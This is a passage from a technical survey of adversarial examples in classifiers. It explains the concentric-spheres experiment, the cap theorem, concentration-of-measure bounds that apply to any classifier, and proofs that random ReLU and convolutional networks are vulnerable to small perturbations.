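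This can happen because the loss rewards confidence as well as correctness. Even when every point is on the right side of the boundary, the optimiser can lower the average loss by making the network more confident on typical points. The loss on a typical point depends mainly on the average coefficient, so training does little to keep each individual coefficient within its range. If one leaves its range, some points will be misclassified, but training almost never samples them. So although the network can represent a perfect solution, minimising the average loss doesn't reliably preserve it.

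### The cap theorem

The drift helps to explain why a few errors remain, but not why they should be close to nearly everything else. For that, Gilmer and colleagues proved a theorem that applies to any classifier at all. If a classifier labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, where p is at least one half but less than 1, then the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

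Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

The proof begins with the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere, which concerns how much a set of points grows when every point within a distance t of it is added. A cap is the part of a sphere beyond a given height in some direction, like the area around the North Pole. Among all sets that cover the same share of the sphere, a cap grows the least. Lévy first proved this in 1951, according to *The Capacity of the Relay Channel* (2017), an information theory paper that uses the same inequality. It is the spherical counterpart of the more familiar fact that a ball has the smallest surface area for a given volume, which *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) also describes.

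If a cap covers the same share of the sphere as a classifier's error set, then for every distance t, at least as much of the sphere lies within t of the error set as within t of the cap. The average distance to the error set is therefore at most the average distance to the cap, so it is enough to calculate the latter.

When n is large, each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions is roughly normal with mean 0 and variance 1/n. A cap that starts at height h therefore covers about 1 − Φ(h√n) of the sphere. If this share equals the error rate, 1 − p, then h = Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. Since a random point has a height close to 0, it has to move about h to reach the cap.

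With 1% error, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, and dividing this by √500, or 22.4, gives an average distance of at most 0.104. On a sphere in three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface starts at height 0.98, near the pole, and a random point is about 1.2 away from it on average. In 500 dimensions, the 1% cap starts at height 0.104, only 6° from the equator. Nearly all of the sphere's area lies close to the equator, so nearly every point is close to the cap.

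To double the average distance to the nearest error from 0.104 to 0.208, the classifier must make about 6,000 times fewer errors. Φ⁻¹(p) has to reach 4.65, which means an error rate of about 1.6 in a million. The table gives the largest possible average distance at several error rates, for 500-dimensional spheres and for spheres whose dimensions match two common image sizes.

| Error rate | n = 500 | n = 3,072 | n = 150,528 |
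|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.138 | 0.056 | 0.008 |
| 1 in a million | 0.213 | 0.086 | 0.012 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.268 | 0.108 | 0.015 |

These distances are for a sphere of radius 1. On a sphere of radius √n, where a typical coordinate has size 1 at any n, the bound is Φ⁻¹(p), which is about 2.3 for a 1% error rate in any number of dimensions. As n grows, the errors get closer relative to the size of the data, but not in absolute l2 distance.

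The theorem doesn't cover a perfect classifier, because its error set is empty. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues nevertheless describe the experiment as showing that adversarial inputs exist "even for an optimal classifier".

### How close trained networks come to the bound

A real error set could be scattered over the sphere in small patches, which would put errors much closer to most points than a single cap would. Gilmer and colleagues checked this on 60 networks. They used the two designs already described and a ReLU network with eight layers and 29 million parameters. They trained each design on 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 100,000 or unlimited points, with four runs per training-set size, each from different starting weights. Several times during training, they used a million random points to estimate the error rate and 100 attacks to estimate the average distance to an error.

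The measured distances were always close to the maximum that the theorem allows for the measured error rate. A few were slightly above it, which must be due to noise in the estimates, in part because the attack doesn't always find the nearest error. The eight-layer network followed nearly the same curve as the quadratic one. The errors of these networks are therefore about as far away as they can be, and a different architecture with the same error rate would hardly increase the distance.

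The comparison leaves out networks whose errors are too rare to count, including many of the 60 later in training and the first ReLU network, whose average distance was 0.18. A cap at that distance would cover about 3 in 100,000 points, which would mean about 300 errors among the 10 million test points from the inner sphere, but the network made none. At an error rate below 3 in 10 million, the maximum average distance under the theorem would be at least 0.22. This network's errors are therefore closer than its accuracy requires, although high-dimensional geometry still accounts for most of the closeness.

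Gilmer and colleagues also concluded that adversarial errors on the spheres show no sign of tampering that a defence could detect. A typical error is close to a point that the network classifies correctly, whether an attacker found the error or it came up by chance.

### Classifiers that solve the task

Since the theorem depends on the error rate, one way to avoid adversarial inputs is to make almost no errors, and several classifiers manage that. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, point out that a classifier that simply compares a point's length with 1.15 withstands every l2 change smaller than 0.15. No classifier can do better, because the spheres are only 0.3 apart.

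The ReLU network's 0.18 is small compared with the distances between random points, but not compared with the gap between the classes. An attacker who may leave the sphere needs to move a point only 0.15 to reach the ideal boundary, and 0.3 to reach the other class. The network's errors are remarkable because they lie on the sphere itself, where the right answer never changes.

Whoever writes the length rule must already know that only length matters. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018) gives a method that works without this knowledge. It uses only the distances between points, which are highly predictable in high dimension. Two points on the inner sphere are usually about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and two on different spheres about 1.64. The method links any two points less than 1.49 apart, so nearly all the inner points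 form one tightly linked group, and the outer points have almost no links. It links a new point by the same rule, and an attacker who moves that point by up to 0.0375 can't change its distances enough to alter this pattern.

The method turns the pattern of links into numerical features, which are eigenvectors of a matrix that records the links, and trains a simple classifier on them. Garg and colleagues proved that the classifier makes almost no errors, even under attack, and that its error rate shrinks exponentially with dimension. This fits the cap theorem, which allows errors to be far away when they are rare enough. But the proof describes behavior as the dimension grows, and in 500 dimensions the pattern of links is less regular. The spread of angles between random points implies that about 0.7% of inner pairs are more than 1.49 apart. The guaranteed budget of 0.0375 is also only a quarter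 of the best possible.

A nearest-neighbour classifier is a more obvious method, but it gets most of the outer sphere wrong. It gives a new point the label of the closest training point, and for a point on the outer sphere that is usually an inner point, since inner points are typically 1.64 away and other outer points 1.84. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, proved that nearest-neighbour classifiers are robust if the training points cover the data densely enough. The number of points needed depends on the dimension of the surface the data lie on, which is 499 here, and they describe the spheres in the original experiment as "under-sampled". The quadratic network gives some support to this reading, since it became perfect with unlimited data but not with a million points.

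Robustness on the spheres also depends on the norm. The midway sphere is the best boundary against l2 changes, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell showed that the best boundary against l∞ changes runs much closer to the inner sphere in places. With these radii and 500 dimensions, their construction puts that boundary at an l2 distance of about 0.033 from the inner sphere at the points where the sphere crosses a coordinate axis. A classifier trained for the best possible l∞ robustness would therefore lose most of its l2 robustness at those points.

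### From spheres to images

The spheres are an unusual dataset because a point's direction carries no information about its label. In a related experiment, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network on two spheres, then moved each training point straight outwards or inwards onto the other sphere. The network misclassified every moved point, although it did well on random test points. Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced this failure to the lack of label information in a point's direction.

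A ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that each unit adds to its sum) can't separate the two spheres. Doubling its input doubles its output, so the sign of the output never changes along a line outward from the centre. Bachmann and colleagues proved that for very wide networks with a single bias at the output, a large enough bias or enough training points removes the failure. They concluded that the problem "does not translate to other datasets directly". They studied different errors from those the on-sphere attack finds, so their remedy doesn't explain the 0.18. But their result is a reason to suspect that the spheres are harder for ordinary networks than their simple description suggests.

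The cap theorem also relies on the sphere being the same in every direction. Gilmer and colleagues tested how much this matters using the MNIST digits, which vary much more in some directions than in others. They treated everything beyond a certain point along the direction of greatest variation as a hypothetical error set, choosing the point so that the set contained 1% of the digits. The average l2 distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. A theorem that covers every possible error set therefore cannot guarantee a smaller average distance for a classifier with 1% error on MNIST.

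Real networks were nowhere near this limit. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of about 1.3. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD had twice the error rate on clean digits, 1.4%, but an attacker had to move an image about 5.0 to find an error. The true distance is probably somewhat shorter, but adversarial training still seems to have pushed the errors several times further away without making them rarer. The cap theorem all but rules this out for the sphere networks that were already close to its bound.

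## Theorems that cover every classifier, and the data that escape them

The cap theorem applies to any classifier, but only to data spread evenly over a sphere. Many other high-dimensional distributions also show concentration of measure, and in 2018 several groups proved similar theorems for them. All these theorems rely on assumptions about the data rather than about networks, training or gradients, so they apply to photographs only to the extent that photographs satisfy those assumptions.

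### The concentration function

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, define concentration with a standard tool from probability theory. Let E_b be a set E together with every point within distance b of it. The concentration function is

α(b) = 1 − (the smallest probability E_b can have, over all sets E with probability at least ½).

α(b) is the largest share of the data that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half of the data. A distribution is concentrated if α(b) is close to zero for some b that is small compared with the typical distance between data points.

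The function has an exact formula for Gaussian data, where each of the n coordinates is an independent standard normal variable. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which dates from the 1970s, if a set has probability Φ(a), then the points within b of it have probability at least Φ(a + b). The sets that grow least are half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat boundary. A set with probability ½ has a = 0, so α(b) = 1 − Φ(b), which is 16% at b = 1, 2.3% at b = 2 and 0.13% at b = 3.

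The dimension n doesn't appear in this formula. But a typical Gaussian point has length √n, which is 55 for n = 3,072 and 388 for n = 150,528, so a step of 3 is a smaller fraction of that length as n grows.

### From a small error set to almost everything

A decent classifier's error set contains much less than half of the data, so the definition of α doesn't apply to it directly. Mahloujifar and colleagues address this in two steps. Suppose the classifier's error rate r is greater than α(b₁).

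1. Expand the error set E by b₁, and suppose for contradiction that the result covers no more than half of the data. The remaining points, S, then hold at least half, so expanding S by b₁ covers at least 1 − α(b₁), which is more than 1 − r. That leaves too little room outside for all of E, so some error lies within b₁ of a point in S. But S contains only points further than b₁ from every error. The expanded error set must therefore cover more than half of the data.
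2. The definition of α now applies to the expanded set. Expanding it by a further b₂ leaves out at most α(b₂) of the data.

For Gaussian data and a 1% error rate, each of the two steps covers a distance of about 2.33, so 99% of the data lie within 4.65 of an error, whatever shape the error set has. That distance is 8% of a typical point's length for n = 3,072 and 1.2% for n = 150,528.

This argument uses the error-region definition, so it doesn't apply to perfect classifiers. It works for any distribution whose concentration function has a known upper bound. Mahloujifar and colleagues apply it to "normal Lévy families", in which the concentration function α(b) is at most k₁·exp(−k₂b²n) for constants k₁ and k₂, with distances scaled so that typical points are about 1 apart. The budget the attacker needs then shrinks as 1/√n. Examples of these families include uniform data on the sphere or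 in the cube and random orderings of n items.

Any distribution with independent coordinates also qualifies if distance means the number of coordinates that differ (the Hamming distance). If there are n coordinates and the error rate is r, changing at most b coordinates is enough to reach an error from at least a fraction 1 − exp(−b²/n)/r of the data. With a 1% error rate, about 170 changes out of 3,072 coordinates, or about 1,180 out of 150,528, are enough for 99% of the data.

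Mahloujifar and colleagues apply the same bound to an attacker who tampers with the training data, because training examples, unlike the pixels in a photograph, are often independent. Suppose a deterministic training method produces a bad model from 1% of random training sets of 50,000 examples. An attacker who can see the whole set can raise that to 99% by replacing about 680 examples with others that are still correctly labelled.

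### The unit cube

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so Shafahi and colleagues work with data in the unit cube. They start from Gaussian points and replace each coordinate z with Φ(z), which makes the points uniform over the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so this mapping multiplies every distance by at most that factor. Perturbations of up to ε in the cube therefore reach at least as much as perturbations of up to √(2π)ε, or about 2.5ε, do in the Gaussian space.

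Now take a class whose region, meaning all the points to which the classifier gives that label, fills less than half the cube. (At most one class can fill more.) Everything outside the region fills at least half, so expanding the outside by ε leaves a volume of at most

1 − Φ(√(2π)ε) ≤ exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

Only points in this leftover volume get the right label and keep it under every change within the budget. If the density of the class is never more than U times the uniform density, the leftover holds at most U times its volume in data. So for a random point of the class, with probability at least

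1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

the classifier either gets the point wrong already or gives a wrong label to something within an l2 distance of ε. The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct. A summary on a University of Maryland website also has −πε².

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3%. A change of length 1 is 4.4% of the distance between random points in the cube for n = 3,072 and 0.6% for n = 150,528.

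This example is less impressive than it looks. If U = 1, the class covers the whole cube evenly, so a classifier that assigns it less than half the cube misclassifies more than half of the class's points before any attack. A fairer example has two classes, each spread evenly over its own half of the cube, so that U = 2 and a perfect classifier exists. The guarantee is then 98.6%, even for the perfect classifier, although each of its adversarial inputs really belongs to the other class.

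### How much depends on the density bound

U can be enormous for ordinary-looking data. If a class spreads evenly over a smaller cube that covers a share s of each coordinate's range, its density is 1/sⁿ times the uniform density. The table shows the smallest l2 budget at which the theorem guarantees anything. The figure in brackets is that budget as a percentage of the distance between random points.

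| Share of each coordinate's range in use | n = 3,072 | n = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 (0.7%) | 0.15 (0.1%) |
| 99% | 3.0 (13%) | 21.9 (14%) |
| 90% | 10.1 (45%) | 71 (45%) |
| 50% | 26 (115%) | 182 (115%) |

If the class covers the full range of every coordinate, the theorem gets much stronger as the dimension n grows. If it covers even 1% less of each range, this advantage disappears, because the perturbation the theorem requires then grows as fast as the distances between points. If it covers only half of each range, the theorem applies only to perturbations larger than the distance between two random points.

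Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging an image by copying pixels has no real effect on the limit either. If each pixel becomes a b×b block, every l2 distance between the original images grows b-fold, and so does the perturbation budget that defeats every classifier. The proof turns a classifier for one size into a classifier for the other by copying pixels in one direction and averaging blocks in the other. In experiments with enlarged MNIST digits, the budget needed to fool adversarially trained networks doubled each time the image width doubled, in line with this rule. Ordinary networks became far easier to fool as the images grew, which Shafahi and colleagues attributed to weak training rather than to a limit on all classifiers.

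The theorem gives the same formula for l∞ changes as for l2, which makes it almost useless for l∞, where realistic budgets are far below 1. A tighter proof wouldn't help much, because the theorem must also hold for a classifier that splits the cube at the midpoint of one coordinate. An attacker with an l∞ budget of 8/255 can flip only 6% of points for that classifier, in any number of dimensions. Spreading a change over many coordinates helps an attacker only if the classifier responds to many coordinates, and this one responds to only one.

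Shafahi and colleagues also cover sparse changes, in which the attacker may alter only k of the n values, but by any amount. The probability of an error is then at least 1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n). In the example with two half-cubes, 99% of points are vulnerable to changes in about 136 of 3,072 values, or 950 of 150,528. This bound also becomes uninformative when U is large.

Letting the classifier answer "don't know" is another possible way out. Its class regions could then be tiny, and the theorem would no longer guarantee a wrong label. But an attacker could still easily push images into "don't know".

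### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, apply the Gaussian assumption to a latent vector rather than to the pixels. They suppose that a generator, such as a neural network, makes each image from this vector, a list of d independent standard normal numbers. They also assume that the generator is smooth, which in the simplest version means that moving the latent vector a distance t changes the image by at most Lt, for some constant L.

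Any classifier of the images also divides the latent space, since each latent vector produces one image and so has one label. If no label covers more than half of the images, the latent vectors outside a given label's region have probability at least ½, and the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to them. Most latent vectors are therefore close to one with a different label, and because the map from latent vectors to images is smooth, the two corresponding images differ only slightly.

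A simplified formula shows that at least 83% of images lie within a distance 2L of an image with a different label. The exact formula raises this minimum to 95% for two equally common labels and 99.5% for ten, because points in smaller regions are closer to an edge. If the images are scaled to have the same average length as the latent vectors, that length is about √d. With L = 1, a change of 2L is then 20% of the average length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The relative size of the change therefore depends on the generator's latent dimension, not on the number of pixels.

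The theorem uses the prediction-change definition, and the altered image is one that the generator could have produced. The theorem applies to people as well as machines, so if photographs came from a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space, small changes would alter people's answers too. Fawzi and colleagues suggest that if people withstand small changes, then no such generator can describe natural images.

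The same method helps to explain why adversarial inputs carry over between models. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the images. The share of images that can be changed to fool both at once is then at least the share the original theorem guarantees for one, minus 2δ. Two accurate classifiers can't disagree often, so they must share many adversarial changes, even if they have nothing else in common.

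Fawzi and colleagues compared the bound with real networks, using a generator with d = 100. For CIFAR-10, they calculated that at least a quarter of images have an adversarial change no longer than 10% of the typical image length. For the most robust network they tested, which was adversarially trained, a change of 0.2% was enough for a quarter of images. The figure was still only 0.8% when the attacker could use only images from the generator. This network is therefore 12 to 50 times more fragile than the theorem requires. Fawzi and colleagues think that part of this gap comes from a pessimistic estimate of the generator's smoothness, but the theorem explains only a small part of the fragility in this test.

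One possible escape is to give each class its own generator. A single smooth generator has to pass gradually from cats to dogs, but separate generators can leave a gap between the two classes.

### A weaker condition on each class

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, treats each class separately, which closes much of that gap. His condition is Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. Let μ be the distribution of a class and ν any other distribution with a density relative to μ. The inequality requires that

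W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ√(2·KL(ν‖μ)).

W₂ is the minimum root-mean-square distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far ν departs from μ. The constant σ acts as the natural noise level of the class.

Let ν be the part of the class that falls in the error set, rescaled to total probability 1. If the error rate on the class is r, the divergence equals ln(1/r). The whole class can therefore move into the error set over a root-mean-square distance of at most σ√(2 ln(1/r)), so the average distance to the nearest error is also at most this. For a 1% error rate, the bound is 3.03σ.

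Marton's blowup lemma extends the argument from the average to nearly all of the class. Once the budget ε exceeds σ√(2 ln(1/r)), the share of points that stay safe is at most exp(−(ε − σ√(2 ln(1/r)))²/(2σ²)). Reducing this share to 1% takes a budget of 6.1σ, compared with 4.65σ in the exact Gaussian calculation, because the lemma covers more distributions.

Those distributions include Gaussians and other log-concave densities (roughly, densities with a single peak and thin tails), uniform data on spheres and similar curved surfaces, and the result of applying a smooth map to any of these, so each class can have its own smooth generator. Dohmatob counts a changed input as adversarial if the classifier's new label differs from the input's original class, but his theorem requires the classifier to make some errors on that class. A gap between classes can still protect a classifier if the gap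 makes errors rare enough.

Dohmatob also states an l∞ version, in which the change needed in each feature shrinks as one over the square root of the number of features. That can't hold for every classifier. On standard normal data, a classifier that errs only when the first feature exceeds 2.33 has a 1% error rate. An attacker must raise that feature by 2.33 on average, however many other features there are.

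For some data, though, tiny l∞ changes defeat every accurate classifier. Dohmatob recounts an example by Tsipras and co-workers in which one feature matches the label 70% of the time and every other feature is noise shifted very slightly, by η, towards the label. Together the weak features reveal the label almost perfectly. If an attacker shifts each of them by 2η, they look exactly like the weak features of the other class. Tsipras and co-workers proved that any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 2.3% accuracy under this attack. A classifier that used only the first feature would stay at 70%, so robustness is possible here, but only with much lower ordinary accuracy.

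### Finding the nearby error

None of these theorems gives a way to find the nearby error. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) formally separates finding an error from the question of whether one exists.

In *Computational Concentration of Measure*, Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) proved that an efficient search always exists when the data's coordinates are independent and the attack is measured by how many of them it changes. Their algorithm starts from a random point and needs only to draw fresh samples from the data and test whether a given point is in the error set. It goes through the coordinates in order and decides whether to replace each value based on how much that value affects the chance of ending in the error set, given the coordinates already settled.

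The number of changes the algorithm needs to reach an error is within a constant factor of the bound in the existence theorem. Its running time is polynomial in the number of coordinates, the inverse of the error rate and the inverse of the allowed failure probability. An earlier method by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody worked only for error rates well above 1/√n.

Etesami and colleagues also proved that a simpler search, which fixes all its test points in advance, needs exponentially many of them. Any efficient search that relies on testing points must also try some far from the original, even though it is looking for a close one. This second limit doesn't apply to PGD, which stays within the budget but uses gradients.

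The result rules out defences that rely on errors being hard to find, but only for data with independent coordinates. Under the error-region definition, the attacker must also be able to check the true label of every test point, which for photographs would mean asking a person each time.

### Localized classes

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked what the data must be like if a robust classifier exists. They asked this because people recognise objects well despite small changes, and some networks have been proved robust on part of their test images.

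Their answer is that at least one class must be localized, meaning that a set with exponentially small volume holds nearly all of its probability. (They call this "concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues introduced "localized" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure, which is nearly the opposite condition in these arguments.) More exactly, if a classifier errs on at most a share δ of the data under l2 changes of up to ε, then at least 1 − δ of some class lies in a set of volume at most C·exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

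The proof is short. Scale the data to fit well inside a ball of radius 1, and let R be the classifier's region for a class that it handles robustly. A point is safe only if the whole ball of radius ε around it lies in R. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a basic result about the volumes of combined sets, then gives

volume(R)^(1/n) ≥ volume(safe points)^(1/n) + ε·volume(unit ball)^(1/n).

Since R fits inside the unit ball, the safe points fill at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of R, which is less than exp(−nε). For n = 3,072 and a budget of 1% of the ball's radius, that is about 4 parts in 100 trillion. Nearly all of the class has to fit into this fraction of R.

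That demand is less severe than it sounds, because a ball of radius 0.99 also fills only 4 parts in 100 trillion of the unit ball. A class can therefore be localized in this sense and still look widely spread. The condition also weakens as the classifier's region grows. Pal and colleagues give the example that if 95% of the data are dogs, a classifier that always answers "dog" is quite robust however the dogs are distributed.

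Localization alone doesn't protect a class from adversarial inputs, because two classes can be localized in the same place or lie next to each other. Suppose one class fills the smaller cube that uses 99% of each coordinate's range, and the other fills the rest of the unit cube. For n = 3,072, a typical point in the first class has some coordinate only about 0.0003 from the dividing surface, so even a perfect classifier has adversarial inputs almost everywhere in that class. The class is vulnerable even though the cube theorem guarantees nothing at that distance.

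Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Each class k must have a set S_k that contains at least a fraction 1 − δ of that class, and at most a fraction γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A robust classifier then exists whose error rate under attack is at most δ + γ. It assigns label k to every point within ε of S_k, after removing any overlaps. The distance is 2ε because two neighbouring sets each need a margin of ε.

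They illustrate this on the sphere, where Shafahi and colleagues had proved a theorem like the one for the cube. One class sits in a small cap of angular radius 0.1, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Within the cap, points' distances from the centre are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, so the density rises without limit towards the centre and the theorem guarantees nothing for this class. The theorem doesn't apply to the second class either, because its region fills more than half the sphere. A flat cut along the edge of the cap separates the two classes perfectly. An attacker who can move each point by at most 0.01 can push only a tenth of the first class over the edge and, in high dimension, almost none of the second.

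These results are consistent with the earlier theorems. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that localization makes U grow exponentially with n, so the cube theorem's guarantee becomes vacuous for small enough budgets. Dohmatob's theorem can still apply to a localized class, but it then allows robust classifiers that make extremely few errors. Suppose two Gaussian classes have σ = 1 and centres 20 apart. A flat boundary halfway between them gives an error rate r of about 10⁻²³. At that rate, the formula σ√(2 ln(1/r)) limits the average distance to an error to 10.3, and the actual average is 10 in any number of dimensions.

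Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists but give no general method for learning it. Finding out whether photographs are localized and well enough separated requires measurement.

### Codimension

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell explain how learning can fail even if the data allow a robust classifier. They assume that each class lies on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The codimension is the difference between these two numbers of dimensions. It is only 1 for the concentric spheres, which are 499-dimensional surfaces in 500-dimensional space, but it is probably very high for photographs.

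To withstand every change of up to ε, a classifier must be right throughout a tube of radius ε around each surface. The tube has the full dimension of the space, however few dimensions the surface has. Training points on the surface show how to label the surface but not the rest of the tube, and each unit of codimension adds a direction in which the classifier can go wrong. A classifier can therefore make no errors on the data and still have adversarial inputs next to every point. This failure differs from the one Gilmer and colleagues found, where the errors were on the spheres themselves.

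Khoury and Hadfield-Menell define the "decision axis" as the set of points whose nearest data points lie on two or more class surfaces. If the surfaces don't touch, a classifier that uses this axis as its boundary still classifies a data point correctly after any change smaller than the shortest distance from the data to the axis. High codimension doesn't reduce that distance, so it doesn't by itself rule out a robust classifier.

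The low dimension of the data thus has two opposite effects. A surface with fewer dimensions than its surroundings has zero volume, so a class on it is as localized as a class can be, and the cube theorem's U is infinite. But such a surface also leaves the classifier unconstrained in many directions, much like the spare directions that let Tanay and Griffin's boundaries tilt. Shafahi and colleagues note that adding a little random noise to every pixel thickens the surface and makes U finite, but U remains huge when the layer is thin.

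The table sets out the results by what they assume and where they fail.

| Theorem | Assumption | Adversarial input means | Conclusion | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Concentrated data; error rate above α(b₁) | A point in the error set | Most data lie close to an error | A perfect classifier; errors that are too rare; data in separate clusters |
| Shafahi and colleagues, cube | Class density at most U; class region under half the cube | New label differs from the original class | Most of the class is already wrong or within a short l2 distance of a wrong label | U that grows exponentially with n; small l∞ budgets |
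| Shafahi and colleagues, sparse changes | The same | The same | Changing about √n values is enough | U that grows exponentially with n |
| Fawzi and colleagues | One smooth generator with Gaussian latent vectors | The classifier's answer changes | Most images are within about 2L of a different answer | A low-dimensional latent space; a generator that isn't smooth |
| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies Talagrand's inequality | New label differs from the original class | Most of the class is within a few σ of an error | A perfect classifier; errors that are too rare; the l∞ version fails in general |
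| Etesami and colleagues | Independent coordinates; a test for errors | A point in the error set | An efficient search finds a nearby error | Dependent coordinates; no way to check true labels |
| Pal and colleagues, necessity | A robust classifier exists | New label differs from the original class | At least one class is localized | Little force if the classifier's region is very large |
| Pal and colleagues, sufficiency | Localized and separated classes | The same | A robust classifier exists | Classes that overlap or nearly touch |
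| Khoury and Hadfield-Menell | Classes on surfaces that don't touch | A wrong label inside the tube around a surface | The decision axis is a robust boundary | Surfaces that touch; training that doesn't find the axis |

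## Proofs about random and trained neural networks

Universal theorems rest on assumptions about the data and cover any classifier, so they can prove little about data for which a robust classifier exists. From 2020 onwards, several groups instead proved results that depend on detailed assumptions about the network's layers, its starting weights and sometimes its training. They assumed almost nothing about the inputs, or only that they had a simple arrangement. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, argued that cases where a robust classifier exists are the most interesting, because people can do the task without being fooled by small changes to the input.

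Many of these proofs also explain why errors are easy to find. Montanari and Wu (2022) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* that isoperimetry alone doesn't explain this.

The earliest proofs are about networks with random weights, as they are when training begins. A random network has learned nothing, so its answers are neither right nor wrong, and "adversarial" here means only that a small change to the input flips the answer.

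### The core calculation

Take inputs with d coordinates of typical size 1, so that their length is √d. A two-layer network with k hidden units computes

f(x) = (1/√k) · [a₁ReLU(w₁·x) + … + aₖReLU(wₖ·x)],

and its label is the sign of f(x). Each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. Each wᵢ has d independent normal entries with variance 1/d, so its length is about 1. The calculation below follows Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*.

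1. **The output.** Every wᵢ·x is a standard normal number. The ReLU sets the negative half to zero, so its squared output averages ½. The random signs make the k terms uncorrelated, and after division by √k the whole sum has a typical size of √½, or 0.71, at any width and any dimension.
2. **The gradient.** The input gradient is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the active units, divided by √k. About half the units are active and each wᵢ has length 1, so the gradient's length is also about 0.71.
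3. **The step.** If the gradient stays steady, a step of length s along it changes the output by 0.71s. The output is roughly normal with standard deviation 0.71, so the step needed to flip its sign is under 0.67 for half of all random networks and under 2.58 for 99% of them.

A 32×32 colour image has length 55 in this scaling, so a step of 2.58 is 4.7% of that length. For a 224×224 image, the same step is 0.7%.

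The attacker's advantage again comes from alignment. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the output equals the dot product of the input and the gradient. With random weights the two are nearly perpendicular, which makes the output smaller by a factor of about √d than if they were aligned. The attacker's change points along the gradient, so it can flip the output's sign with only about 1/√d of the input's length. For a random linear classifier, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) note in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a much shorter change usually can't flip the sign, so 1/√d is essentially the best an attacker can do.

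The hard part of the proof is showing that the gradient changes little along the step. If the activation function is smooth, the gradient changes by only about s/√d over a step of length s, which is negligible until s approaches √d. A ReLU network's gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, but few units switch over a short step. A step of 2.58 at right angles to a 32×32 colour image turns the input by 2.7°, so a random unit switches with probability 2.7/180, or 1.5%, if the direction is chosen without looking at the weights. Bubeck and colleagues had to bound the change over all directions at once, which is why their theorem limits the network's width. They regard the result as a theoretical confirmation of the linearity hypothesis.

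### From shrinking layers to many layers

Daniely and Schacham proved the first result of this kind for l2 changes. They built on work by Shamir and co-workers, who had shown that altering a few coordinates is enough to fool a classifier but had put no limit on the size of each change. Daniely and Schacham pointed out that even for a linear classifier with ordinary weights, one of those coordinates may have to move by about √d, far outside the range of a valid image.

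Their own theorem requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before. Under that condition, gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, flips the network's answer by moving the input at most about 1/√d of its length, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem holds for any distribution of inputs because they fix the input before drawing the weights. They also ran a small experiment on networks of two to eight layers, trained to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. With the digits rescaled to length 28, gradient descent flipped most answers within a distance of a few units.

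Bubeck and colleagues needed only one gradient step, and their result for two-layer networks allows more hidden units than input coordinates, up to a number that grows almost exponentially with a power of d. They also observed that the attacker can replace the gradient with the sum of all the aᵢwᵢ. This sum doesn't depend on the input, so a single direction works for nearly every input.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. Their proof divides the network at its bottlenecks, the layers narrower than everything before them. A bottleneck limits how many dimensions the neighbourhood of an input can occupy, and therefore how many ways the gradient can change in later layers. Montanari and Wu then removed the upper limit on width. They proved near-linearity only along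 the attack direction, rather than throughout a ball around the input. This weaker condition is also more plausible for real networks, because Sotoudeh and Thakur counted many flat pieces between images and their adversarial versions.

Depth must be limited, though, because a very deep random network can give every input the same label, which leaves no adversarial inputs. Bartlett and colleagues proved that this probably happens in a random ReLU network with at least d³ layers and suitable widths. Each layer reduces the angle between inputs; by their formula for very wide layers, two perpendicular inputs are 71° apart after one layer, 60° after two and about 5° after a hundred. The researchers don't know how sensitivity changes at intermediate depths.

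### Convolutional networks and random rotations

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, so its connections are no longer independent. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely (2025) handled this dependence with a symmetry argument.

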